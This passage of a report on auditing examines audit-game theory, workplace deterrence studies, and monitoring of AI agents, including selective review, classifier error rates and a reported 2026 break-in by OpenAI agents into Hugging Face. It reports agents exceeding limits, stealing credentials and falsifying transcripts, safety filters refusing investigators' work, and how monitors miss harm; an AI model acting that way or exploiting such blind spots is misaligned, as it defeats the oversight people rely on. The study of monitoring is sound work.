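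Their audit plan has two parts. The first limits the time spent on each type of alert, so that a noisy type can't use up the whole budget. The second is the order in which auditors work through the types, which is chosen at random according to fixed probabilities. In one small test on made-up data with four alert types, the best plan used four different orders, with probabilities of 36, 38, 12 and 14 percent. Finding the best plan is hard for a computer even for a simplified version of the problem, but with suitable settings their search method came within about 1 percent of the best result on that data.

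For the hospital test, the researchers used access logs from 28 workdays in 2017 and looked for personal connections between employee and patient. They defined seven alert types from four signs: the same surname, the same department, the same home address, and homes within half a mile of each other. Together these produced an average of about 421 alerts a day. The researchers then simulated 50 employees who could each snoop on any of 50 patients. They gave each type of snooping a value between 10 and 27 and set the penalty for getting caught at 15.

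Yan and colleagues' plan deterred every simulated employee when there was enough time to check 90 alerts a day, about a fifth of the total. Checking the most harmful types of alert first performed very badly. The researchers attribute this to predictability, since would-be violators can work out from a fixed order which types will go unchecked.

The four most valuable alert types, which combine signs such as a shared surname and a shared address, produced about 91 alerts on an average day. An auditor who checked those first would have had almost no time left for the other three types. An employee who looked up a colleague's record would have triggered one of those three, and could have kept a benefit of 12 with almost no risk of being caught.

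These results come from a simulation of unusually calculating employees, who knew the audit plan and responded perfectly to it. The researchers chose the values and penalties and treated every employee as a potential snoop. They acknowledge that they don't know how sensitive the results are to those choices. The comparison still exposes a problem with pure risk ranking. If the auditor starts at the top of the list each day and stops when time runs out, people can learn where she usually stops.

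*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) offers efficient audit policies but leaves noisy or partial verification for future work. Its "agents" are strategic parties in a game, not AI systems, but this is another gap in the theory that matters to anyone using a language model as the reviewer. An auditor whose checks sometimes miss a violation can compensate by raising the audit rate, as in the 6.25 percent example, but that correction fails if an employee knows which violations the reviewer tends to miss.

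### Do people respond to audits as the theory predicts?

Two field experiments tested this on people at work. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested the "rational cheater" model, in which employees shirk whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, at a telephone call centre. The researchers varied how closely the company monitored its employees and observed how much they shirked.

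Many employees behaved as the model predicts, but many others did not respond to the changes in monitoring. So the 5 percent threshold applies to only some of the workforce. If many employees wouldn't sell the customer list even if they were never audited, extra checks on them deter nothing, but the employer still pays for the checks and the employees have to put up with them.

The other experiment, reported in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), was a randomised trial on more than 600 publicly funded village road projects in Indonesia. Before the trial, a project had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Some villages learned that an audit was now certain. Independent engineers estimated the prices and quantities of everything used in each road, and Olken measured corruption as "missing expenditure", the gap between those estimates and the villages' official spending reports.

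Raising the chance of an audit from 4 to 100 percent reduced missing expenditure by eight percentage points. In the working paper *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2005) concluded that this reduction more than justified the cost of the audits. Encouraging villagers to help monitor the projects had little average effect.

The engineers worked independently of the auditors, so the fall they measured is evidence that less money went missing. If Olken had instead counted the problems that auditors found, more audits would have raised the count even if behaviour had not changed.

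By Becker's formula, a 4 percent chance of an audit deters theft only if the penalty is more than 25 times the gain, even if the audit catches every theft. At 100 percent, the penalty only has to exceed the gain. The trial therefore compared very weak deterrence with about the strongest that auditing can provide. It doesn't show what a company would achieve by raising its audit rate from 4 to 10 percent, which is closer to the decision most security teams face. Auditing every road is also more practical than reading 80,000 agent actions a day, because a road is a large project that takes time to build.

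### What a 1 percent random sample finds

For AI agents, a random sample is most useful for discovering faults. The hypothetical company with 10,000 runs a day, 10 of them harmful, could have someone read a random 1 percent of its runs in full. At eight actions per run and thirty seconds per action, reading those 100 runs would take about six hours and forty minutes, or one person's working day.

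Each harmful run has a 99 percent chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 10 are left out is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent, so the reviewer has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing any of that day's harmful runs.

Suppose a reviewer reads a random 1 percent of runs, and a fault causes 10 harmful runs a day, or 300 in a month. The chance that she reads none of the 300 is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent, so she has about a 95 percent chance of reading at least one. If she fails to recognise a fifth of the harmful runs she reads, her chance of catching at least one falls to about 91 percent.

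On average, about one in 100 harmful runs will enter the sample, which at this rate means one every ten days. A company can probably accept that delay and correct the mistakes afterwards if each harmful run sends a customer the wrong form letter, but it can't if each one leaks a customer's medical history.

Random checks suit harms that recur, are fairly small each time and can be repaired. They are nearly useless against a rare disaster. If an agent deletes a live database once a year, a 1 percent sample has a 1 percent chance of including that run. Even if it does, the data will be gone by the time anyone reads the record. An action like that needs a gate or an approval prompt, however rarely it occurs.

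A random sample also lets the company estimate how many runs are harmful. Over 30 days the reviewer reads 3,000 runs, and at the true rate of 0.1 percent she would expect to find about three harmful ones. With so few, the 95 percent range is wide, from roughly 0.02 to 0.3 percent of runs, or between 2 and 30 a day. If she found none, and could reliably recognise harmful runs, the company could be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.1 percent, though it couldn't conclude that its agents were safe.

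### Why a risk score needs a random sample beside it

A tax office that audits only the returns its software flags will learn almost nothing about the rest. If a new form of evasion looks ordinary, the software won't flag it, nobody will audit it, and next year's software will have no examples of it to train on. The audit records may even make the software appear to be improving, because it keeps finding more of the kind of evasion it already detects.

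A risk score can also miss harmful agent runs without reviewers noticing. Suppose a company uses a score to pick 500 runs a day for review, and these include 6 of the day's 10 harmful runs. The reviewers find those 6 but can't see the other 4, which are among the 9,500 runs they don't read. A random 1 percent sample of those unread runs would be 95 a day, or 2,850 a month, and would include about one of the 120 harmful runs that the score missed that month. Because each sampled run represents about 100 unread runs, finding even one harmful run suggests that the score may be missing many more.

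Every random check uses time that the auditor could have spent on something more suspicious. A company that can read 100 runs a day might choose 80 by highest risk score and 20 at random. Checking 20 random runs a day gives about a 45 percent chance of finding the recurring fault within a month and about 84 percent within three months, compared with 95 percent in one month if all 100 are chosen at random. The right number of random checks depends on how well the company understands its agents. It makes sense to do more after a change of model or tools, and fewer once they have turned up nothing new for a while.

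Reviewers should not be told which runs were chosen at random. A reviewer who knows a run is random will expect it to be harmless and may read it less carefully.

### When targeting falls on the same people

Risk scores can also send most audits to one group of employees, even if nobody intended it. Two alert types in the hospital study show how this could happen. The most common one fires when an employee and a patient have the same surname, and it produced about 183 alerts a day. Employees with common surnames will match more patients by coincidence, and surnames follow family and ethnic background. The other type fires when an employee and a patient live near each other, so staff who live close to the hospital will probably trigger it more often than those who commute from another town.

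The records can then make the imbalance look justified. Suppose a company has two groups of 2,000 employees, and 1 percent of each group breaks the rules. The score selects 500 people from the first group and 100 from the second. Within each group, it identifies violators no better than chance. Auditors will find about five violators in the first group and one in the second. A manager who looks only at the totals will think the first group is five times worse, although auditors found one violator per hundred audits in both. A new score trained on the list of known violators will probably select even more people from the first group.

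A random sample of all employees would show that the two groups break the rules equally often. It would also spread the burden of unnecessary audits more evenly. Before relying on a score, an organisation should compare how often the score selects people from each group and how many violations auditors find per hundred audits of each group. If one group gets many more audits but yields fewer violations per audit, the score is selecting its members on weaker grounds than members of other groups.

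Risk-based checks on agents can still single out employees for the work they do. An agent's actions are recorded under the name of the employee it works for, so a rule that flags data exports will mostly flag the agents of people whose jobs involve exports. A manager might then see thirty security reviews next to one employee's name and none next to a colleague's, when the only difference between them is that the first employee works with mailing firms.

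### What carries over to AI agents

Deterrence depends on the fear of a penalty, and an AI agent has no salary or career to lose. It also begins each run unaware of past audits unless someone gives it a record of them. The 5 percent threshold therefore does not apply to agents. Telling villages that an audit was certain may have changed what people did before any auditor arrived, but auditing an agent does not change the risk of its next run if the audit finds nothing and leads to no change.

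Checks on agents have to reduce harm in other ways. A check can block the action before it takes effect. It can reveal a fault that someone then repairs, perhaps by narrowing a permission or adding a rule that an address found in an email doesn't count as a trusted destination. It can also supply examples for retraining the model.

Correcting a mistake has a wider effect with agents than with people. If one clerk learns not to trust addresses in emails, other clerks may still make the mistake, whereas a company that fixes the rule for one agent can apply it to every later run. Copies of an agent also tend to share faults, so reading a few hundred runs can reveal more about the other runs than reading a few hundred employees' files would reveal about their colleagues.

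The question for the auditor then becomes how much harm the company can tolerate before someone finds the fault. If she samples a share s of runs, and recognises a share d of the harmful ones she reads, the average number of harmful runs up to and including the first one she detects is

1 / (s × d).

With a 1 percent random sample and a reviewer who recognises 80 percent of harmful runs, an average of 125 harmful runs will have happened by the time one is caught. To reduce that to 20, a company would have to sample 6.25 percent of its runs. At 10,000 runs a day, that means reviewing 625, which is full-time work for about six people. If the harm is serious enough to justify that much review, it may be cheaper to require a check before the action that causes it. These figures also assume that someone fixes the fault once it is found. If reports sit unread for a month, the company pays for detection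 while the harm continues.

The people around an agent can still respond to incentives. A sales manager who tells her agent to export a customer list knows that her name is on the request, so a known audit rate might deter her from misusing the list. An attacker who forges an email probably can't be punished, but he can try different approaches and keep using whichever works. If the company reviews only uploads of more than 1,000 records, he can learn to ask for 900. The case for unpredictable checks is as strong for agents as for hospital staff, because someone who studies the rules may be choosing what the agent reads.

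Retraining is the closest thing to a penalty for an AI agent, since trainers can mark down the behaviour that auditors catch. But this may teach the model to avoid what auditors notice, which is not always the same as avoiding harm. An agent may also behave differently when it infers that it is being observed, so good results from checks it can detect may not reflect how it behaves in other runs. Auditors can reduce this problem by letting agents work as usual and then choosing logged runs at random to read, so that nothing during a run can reveal that it will be checked.

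## How much harm by AI agents is missed when only selected actions are reviewed?

Zhang and colleagues at Purdue University tested a two-stage system in which fixed rules select some of an AI agent's actions and a second language model judges only those. This selective review missed 22 of 81 harmful runs. When the model reviewed every action, it missed 15. Both methods missed 12 of these runs.

The runs come from OpenAgentSafety, a set of 356 tasks in a simulated office where the agent has a command line, files, a web browser and a chat program. In some tasks, simulated colleagues press the agent to do something unsafe. In others, the request is harmless, but a careless agent can still do damage. The researchers replayed existing recordings rather than running new agents. The benchmark's creators had released these recordings of four older models: Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.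 The researchers kept a recording only if two separate judgements of it agreed, one from software that checked the state of the office afterwards and one from a language model that read the run. They held back 149 of the remaining 303 recordings for the final test.

The gate began with a single rule, which sent the reviewer any action that could change something or send information out. Another model then rewrote the rules and the reviewer's instructions over five rounds, each time after seeing examples of missed harm and false alarms. The researchers accepted a new version only if it raised the score

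J = detection rate − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (tokens used / tokens used at the start).

Under this formula, halving the token bill counts for as much as catching another 5 percent of the harmful runs. On the 149 held-back runs, the results were:

| | Every action reviewed | Starting rules | Tuned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught | 81.5 percent | 37.0 percent | 72.8 percent |
| Harmless runs flagged | 11.8 percent | 13.2 percent | 5.9 percent |
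| Model reviews per run | 8.15 | 6.64 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 34,000 | 14,600 |

With the starting rules, the reviewer caught half as many harmful runs as with the tuned ones, despite reviewing nearly three times as many actions. Tuning improved both the selection of actions and the reviewer's instructions, so better selection doesn't explain the whole difference. A company that writes one broad rule and a generic instruction should expect results closer to those in the middle column.

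The tuned system caught 95.0 percent of the harmful runs that the researchers had used to tune it. On a second batch, held back to check the tuning, it caught 78.0 percent but also flagged 24.2 percent of the harmless runs (8 of 33), about four times the rate in the final test (4 of 68). The researchers attribute the higher rate to harmless runs that repeatedly looked suspicious to the reviewer. The samples are small, but a company can't know in advance which batch its own work will resemble.

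The gap in detection is also uncertain. Full review caught ten harmful runs that selective review missed, and selective review caught three that full review missed. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 9 percent of the time. The true gap could be close to zero or noticeably larger than the 9 percentage points in this test.

### Why ten harmful runs got through

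In five of the ten runs that only full review caught, the gate never sent the decisive action to the reviewer. Three of these actions were a software package upgrade, a call from a Python program that wasn't on the gate's keyword list, and a final report that no rule covered. The other two were clicks in a web browser. The recordings identify a click by the item's number on the page, without the words on the button, so the gate couldn't distinguish "Cancel" from "Delete". More detailed logs would help with the clicks, and new rules could cover the other three actions, but not kinds of harm that nobody has listed.

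In the remaining five runs, the reviewer saw the relevant action but judged it too mildly. The system flags a run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, and a reviewer that reads eight actions has more chances to reach three than one that reads two. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the three-verdict rule, detection fell to 61.7 percent for full review and 63.0 percent for selective review. In this test, reading everything helped mainly because several suspicious verdicts could together flag a run. A company might get much of that benefit by having the model read the whole run after its first suspicious verdict, though the researchers did not test this.

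Fourteen of the 59 detections depend entirely on refusals by a safety filter, not on the reviewer's judgement. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its provider's filter refused to process 15 of the 347 requests that the tuned system sent. The researchers counted each refusal as a flag. Without those 14 detections, the detection rate would be at least 55.6 percent for selective review and at least 64.2 percent for full review. The rates could be higher because the review of a run stopped at the refusal and might otherwise have found something later. In one case, the filter refused a task that asked for screenshots "silently" every few seconds, but accepted the same request once the researchers removed that word.

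The same filters hindered investigators after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack records with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff switched to a model that they could download and run on their own computers. A company that relies on a model to review its agents should decide beforehand how to treat a refusal. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating it as an alarm, since a system that skips refused cases without alerting anyone would miss many of the worst ones.

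Other features of the test probably make both methods look better than they would in use. The researchers kept only the recordings on which two judges agreed, which removed many unclear cases. They also left out runs in which the agent attempted something unsafe but didn't finish. Finally, because the test used recordings, it couldn't capture how a live agent may try another way of doing the same thing after an action is blocked, or how an attacker can change tactics.

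The researchers also ran two simulations of their own, in which attackers tried to extract a secret key or destroy a data store. Full and selective review each caught all 20 attacks and flagged none of the 20 harmless runs, but selective review used 82 percent fewer tokens in one simulation and 86 percent fewer in the other. The simulations were a weak test for false alarms, because the harmless runs were so routine that they almost never triggered the gate. Among other things, the researchers still want to test harmless runs that include legitimate sensitive operations.

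### The same rates at 10,000 runs a day

The hypothetical company with 10,000 runs a day has 10 harmful runs among them. If the Purdue rates held there, its day would look like this, assuming that a person spends four minutes on each flagged run:

| | Every action reviewed | Selected actions reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught, out of 10 | About 8 | About 7 |
| False alarms | 1,179 | 589 |
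| Flagged runs that are harmful | 1 in 146 | 1 in 82 |
| Time to read the flagged runs | 79 hours | 40 hours |

On the test set, 59 of the selective system's 63 flags were correct. At the company, about 590 of 597 would be wrong. The share of flags that are correct is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. When harm is rare, this comes to roughly b × d / f, so the false-positive rate matters far more than most people would guess. With a base rate of 0.1 percent, the selective system's flags are correct 1.2 percent of the time. If it caught every harmful run and nothing else changed, that share would rise only to 1.7 percent. Halving the false-positive rate would roughly double it.

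For half of the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about 0.07 percent of harmless runs, or seven a day. A test with 68 harmless runs cannot show that a system is that accurate, because even if it had flagged none of them, it could still wrongly flag more than 4 percent of harmless runs in general. The company would need to test the system on roughly 4,100 harmless runs without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.07 percent.

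Reviewing every run instead of a selection would catch about one more harmful run a day, but it would also produce 590 more false alarms and require 39 more hours of reading. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the extra run would do. The company also has to decide what happens when a run is flagged. In the Purdue design, a flag shuts the agent down, so 589 harmless tasks would stop partway through each day unless a person checked the flags first.

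These daily figures are not forecasts. At the 24.2 percent rate from the tuning check, selective review would produce about 2,400 false alarms. The real number could also be much lower than 589, because many benchmark tasks tempt the agent to act unsafely and most office work doesn't. A company can measure its own false-positive rate in a week or two by running the check in the background and having someone read the flagged runs. Measuring the miss rate takes longer, because someone also has to read a random sample of the unflagged runs.

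### How often auto mode gets it wrong

For Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic has measured false alarms on real work. Anthropic tested both stages of the classifier, the quick decision and the careful second look, on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out:

| Test set | Measure | Quick decision only | Both stages |
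|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False-positive rate | 8.5 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6 percent | 17 percent |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8 percent | 5.7 percent |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms, but it also reverses some correct blocks, so the miss rate on overeager actions more than doubles. If the hypothetical company sent all of its 80,000 daily actions through the classifier, the quick decision alone would block about 6,800 harmless ones, while both stages together would block about 320.

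These rates can't be compared directly with the Purdue rates because they are per action, not per run. At 0.4 percent per action, and if the errors are independent, a harmless run of eight actions has about a 3 percent chance of at least one wrong block. That is in the same range as the 5.9 percent of harmless runs that the Purdue system flagged. A wrong block also does less damage in auto mode, because the agent can usually try another approach.

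Anthropic calls the 17 percent "the honest number", and it is the most relevant of the three to everyday use. But it represents nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also be more likely to miss. The rates also exclude file reads and edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier.

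Anthropic's engineers reworded the classifier's instructions to try to stop it from treating vague requests as consent, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic had more success with outside help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that had worked. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

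The 7 percent includes attacks Anthropic already had when it made its changes, so the rate on new attacks may be higher. Anthropic also warns that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that readers should not take 7 percent as the miss rate on real traffic. Its announcement gives no false-positive rate for the new version. The improvement is hard to judge without that figure, because a classifier can always miss fewer attacks by blocking more actions.

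Another result in the same announcement is weak evidence that the classifier works. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models in auto mode with instructions hidden in the material they were reading, and none succeeded. But even with the permission checks switched off, such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 percent of the time on average. The models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch.

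### OpenAI's review of nearly every coding session

AI developers also review their own agents' work on a large scale. METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, examined monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be fooled or switched off.

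OpenAI's monitoring system comes closest to full surveillance. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews more than 99.9 percent of the traffic from the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use. It reads the entire session, including the staff member's messages, the agent's actions and their results, and the agent's written reasoning. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigns a category and a severity level, and people see only the sessions it flags.

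Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from employees testing the monitor. No real session triggered an alert of the highest severity.

That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions. At the hypothetical company, OpenAI's monitor would raise at most one a day, compared with about 600 for the Purdue system. OpenAI's monitor may be much better at ignoring harmless work, it may use a higher bar for what counts as moderate, or it may miss a lot of harm. The number of alerts is consistent with all three explanations, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic.

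OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, as well as others that nobody had. The monitor could still miss most harmful sessions, because employees report what they notice, which tends to be conspicuous. Suppose there were 1,000 harmful sessions, and employees reported the 50 most obvious. A monitor that caught those 50 and only a tenth of the other 950 would flag every reported session and 95 unreported ones, but miss the remaining 855.

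A stronger test is to plant known harmful sessions among ordinary ones and count how many the monitor flags. OpenAI ran a similar test with an agent that tries to sabotage code, and the company's latest monitor caught every attempt. OpenAI says this test is easier in several respects than monitoring real work.

The 30-minute delay also understates how long harm can go unnoticed, because it starts when the session ends. In a coding task that takes ten minutes, a harmful change might stand for 40 minutes before anyone hears of it. An agent that works for three days could do harm in the first hour, and the review would not begin until it had finished the job.

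By the summer, OpenAI had a model that could work for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff paused internal use of this model after it repeatedly acted outside its limits. Many existing controls judged one action at a time, so they could miss a harmful sequence of actions. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the sequence as it develops and can pause the session. The user then decides whether to continue.

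OpenAI staff tested the new monitor by recreating a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than the old safeguards had, and staff judged everything it missed to be low severity. OpenAI gives no counts. It cautions that the model doesn't always misbehave in the same way when a situation is repeated, so some of the improvement could be chance.

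The low-severity label may also understate the risk. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it took effect. Someone grading the outcome would call that minor, though the same action on a faster machine could have destroyed hours of work.

### How long the Hugging Face break-in went unnoticed

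The 99.9 percent coverage didn't extend to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. They were taking a test of hacking skill in a closed research environment. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding and paid less attention to research work.

OpenAI did have ordinary security monitoring in the research environment, and it raised three alerts that turned out to matter:

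| Alert | How long the activity had been going on | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | About a day since agents had gained administrator access to an internal service | On-call staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that it could continue |
| 5 July | Nine days since the same access began, and a day since the service had crashed | Staff took the service offline and added restrictions, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
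| 19 July | Eleven and a half days since agents had regained access to the internet | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

In late May, an internal team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several such warning signs or failed to act on them. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

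The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face on 11 July, eight days before the third alert. OpenAI linked the two on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly announced the break-in. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner, in the same week as its announcement and so at most about five days after the first data left. A model that sorts its security signals had connected several of them. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

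Both companies had access to extensive records. In a passage in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face says it recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July by piecing together logs from a workspace the agents had used and matching them with its own logs. On OpenAI's side, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

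At thirty seconds each, a person would need about 583 hours to read those 70,000 items. Software is much faster. Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to analyse their log, and finished in hours a job that they say would usually take days. But they did this after the attack, and OpenAI likewise reviewed millions of old runs only once the incident was known. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the main model involved. The evidence had been in the records for weeks or months before anyone looked for it.

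The records weren't entirely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The Purdue test's detection rates depend on the assumption that nobody can tamper with the trace, so they wouldn't hold where an agent had done so.

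More logging would not have changed what happened on 27 June, because the software raised an alert within about a day and the people who read it correctly identified the source, then decided that the test could go on. OpenAI now expects staff who receive an alert about an agent's behaviour to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also says that its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff also tested a selective check that customers can already use, in which a second model reviews only actions that need extra permissions. In preliminary tests on recordings from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run they tried. Both claims are OpenAI's own and benefit from hindsight. If the second is right, a selective check in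 the research environment would have done more good than the near-complete review of coding sessions, which did not cover that environment.

Even an alert that staff take seriously can come too late to prevent harm. On 19 July, the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys from OpenAI's own systems less than three hours after the third alert, while staff were still investigating. These included credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

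## Do background logs with anomaly alerts reduce incidents?

Background logging is meant to reduce incidents by recording everything and raising an alert when something looks wrong. This works only if the system records the action, an alert picks it out, and someone responds. OpenAI had records of its agents' activity in June and got an alert within about a day, but staff let the hacking test continue, so the records and alert prevented nothing.

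A study can show the effect of one of these steps only if that step differs between the groups it compares. If a company installs logging, alerts and a new investigator in the same week and incidents halve, nobody can tell which of them caused the drop. Three field studies of employees come closer to separating these effects because each changed only some of the steps.

### Theft alerts in 392 restaurants

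*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), a working paper later published in a journal, studied Restaurant Guard, a program that flags suspected theft by waiters and bartenders. The technology company NCR sells the program as an add-on for its restaurant tills. The data cover 392 restaurants from five US chains between March 2010 and February 2012.

In the most common theft in the data, a customer pays cash for a soda and leaves. The waiter then uses the till to move the soda to the bill of a new table that has ordered the same drink, reprints the first bill without it, and pockets the difference. Other waiters take the cash and then cancel the item as a mistake, or record the meal as free.

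The tills had recorded all of these steps, with the time and the waiter's identity, before Restaurant Guard was introduced. The program added a weekly report to managers, naming the employees and the suspected amounts. NCR also ran the detection software on the older records, so the researchers could count suspected thefts from before the reports began, which managers had never been shown. The recording and the measure of theft therefore stayed the same throughout, while the reports and managers' responses to them were new.

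NCR installed the program in restaurants on different dates, depending on its installation team's schedule. The dates apparently had little to do with theft or revenue at each site. Pierce and colleagues compared the change in restaurants that had the program with the change over the same weeks in restaurants still waiting for it. A busy holiday season would affect both groups, so the comparison removes its effect.

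| Weekly measure per restaurant | Average in the data | Change after the reports began |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected theft | $108 | Down $24, or 22 percent |
| Total revenue | $43,697 | Up $2,975, or about 7 percent |
| Drink sales | $8,879 | Up $927, or about 10.5 percent |
| Tips as a share of the bill | 14.8 percent | Up 0.3 percentage points |

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis 60 times for each measure with the restaurants' start dates randomly shuffled. At most one or two of the 60 runs produced a statistically significant effect, and those effects were much smaller than the real ones. The fall in theft grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, so it wasn't a brief reaction to something new, though the third-month figure comes from a partly different set of restaurants.

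Few managers said they had fired anyone. Training new waiters is expensive, the reports implicated a large share of the staff, and some managers worried that accusations would cause resentment. Most managers seem to have announced the program or let word of it spread. Theft per hour fell by five or six cents whether the researchers followed the same employees over time or looked at each restaurant's whole staff, which suggests that existing employees changed their behaviour. Employees with suspected thefts in their past became more likely to leave, but not especially in the two weeks after an alert, so they probably quit rather than being fired.

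The study is good evidence that alerts can reduce theft when managers use them and employees know about them. It can't separate the effect of the reports from the effect of telling waiters about Restaurant Guard. The announcement alone might have had much the same result, even if managers had never opened a report.

### Why revenue rose by more than the detected theft

The gain in revenue was more than 120 times the fall in suspected theft, partly because Restaurant Guard counts only the most blatant cases. Its designers set it to miss many thefts rather than accuse an honest waiter, and managers believed the true losses were considerably larger. When a waiter stops stealing altogether, the restaurant may therefore keep far more money than the small fall in theft that the program records.

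Customers also tipped more generously, which hidden theft alone doesn't explain. Pierce and colleagues think waiters who could no longer steal put more effort into selling and service, because tips were the other way to raise their income. At a tip rate of 14.8 percent, an extra $2,975 in weekly sales brings in about $440 in tips, or roughly $28 for each of the 15 or 16 servers working in an average week, before they share any with other staff.

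Managers may also have spent less time looking for theft and more time running the restaurant. The published version of *Cleaning House* considers two other explanations: employees may work harder when they think the workplace is fair, and they may believe management is watching everything else more closely.

NCR began sending managers weekly rankings of waiters' productivity at the same time, which may have contributed to the gains. The rankings are unlikely to be the main cause, because bartenders, whom they left out, showed similar gains, and highly ranked waiters didn't get better shifts. Some employees may also have switched from stealing cash to stealing food and drink, which the tills couldn't detect. If so, total theft fell by less than the reports suggest.

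Employers without tipped staff probably won't see the same extra benefit, because a clerk on a fixed salary who can no longer sell customer lists has no obvious reason to work harder at anything else.

### Warning e-mails to hospital staff

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre that varied only the response to flagged access. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees for opening patient records without authority. The centre e-mailed a warning to 219 of them on the night of the access and sent nothing to the other 225. It disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

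Of the 219 employees who got an e-mail, 4 (2 percent) again opened records they had no right to see. Of the 225 in the control group, who got no e-mail, 90 (40 percent) did so, committing 326 further violations between them. The system had logged and flagged both groups, so the difference came from the e-mail.

Nearly all of the repeat violations, 313 of the 326, involved the same patient as the first one. The e-mail mainly stopped people from going back to a record they had already opened. In the control group, only 13 violations involved a different patient, which is too few to show whether a warning also stops employees from snooping on other patients. The trial had no unmonitored group, so it can't show how many people the monitoring had already deterred.

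The article is inconsistent about randomisation. Its title calls the trial nonrandomised, but its methods section says the centre randomly selected the employees who got the e-mail, without explaining how. MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, calls it randomised. If staff helped choose who got a warning, they might have picked people who were likely to listen. That seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2 and 40 percent, but it is a reason to doubt the headline figure of 95 percent effectiveness. The methods section also contains a sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs that seems to belong to a different study.

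According to the sample in the registry entry, the e-mail named the patient and the date, stated that the privacy office was investigating, and asked for answers within five days. An organisation that sends a vaguer message, or never follows up, may get a weaker result.

Nick Culbertson, one of the three authors, also had a financial interest in the outcome. He is chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, which HIPAA Journal describes as a healthcare compliance analytics firm. The registry lists Protenus as the trial's lead sponsor, and the company promotes the result on its website, on a page titled *JAMA Open Network Article*. None of this makes the result wrong, but an independent repetition with a documented random draw would be very valuable.

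### Badges that recorded hand-washing

In the third study, the recording itself changed. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) examined 71 hospital units that gave nurses and other caregivers radio badges, which recorded whether they used the sanitiser dispenser near a patient's room. The units started at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate the effect of the badges from general trends in hand hygiene.

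UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, a summary from the business school where one of the authors now works, reports that compliance rose when the badges were introduced, with daily dispenser use per bed jumping from 28.4 to 46. Workers without badges didn't change their habits. Use kept rising until month 20, then declined, and after three years it was back to its first-month level. That was still well above the level before the badges, and at that rate of decline the gain would have lasted about ten years.

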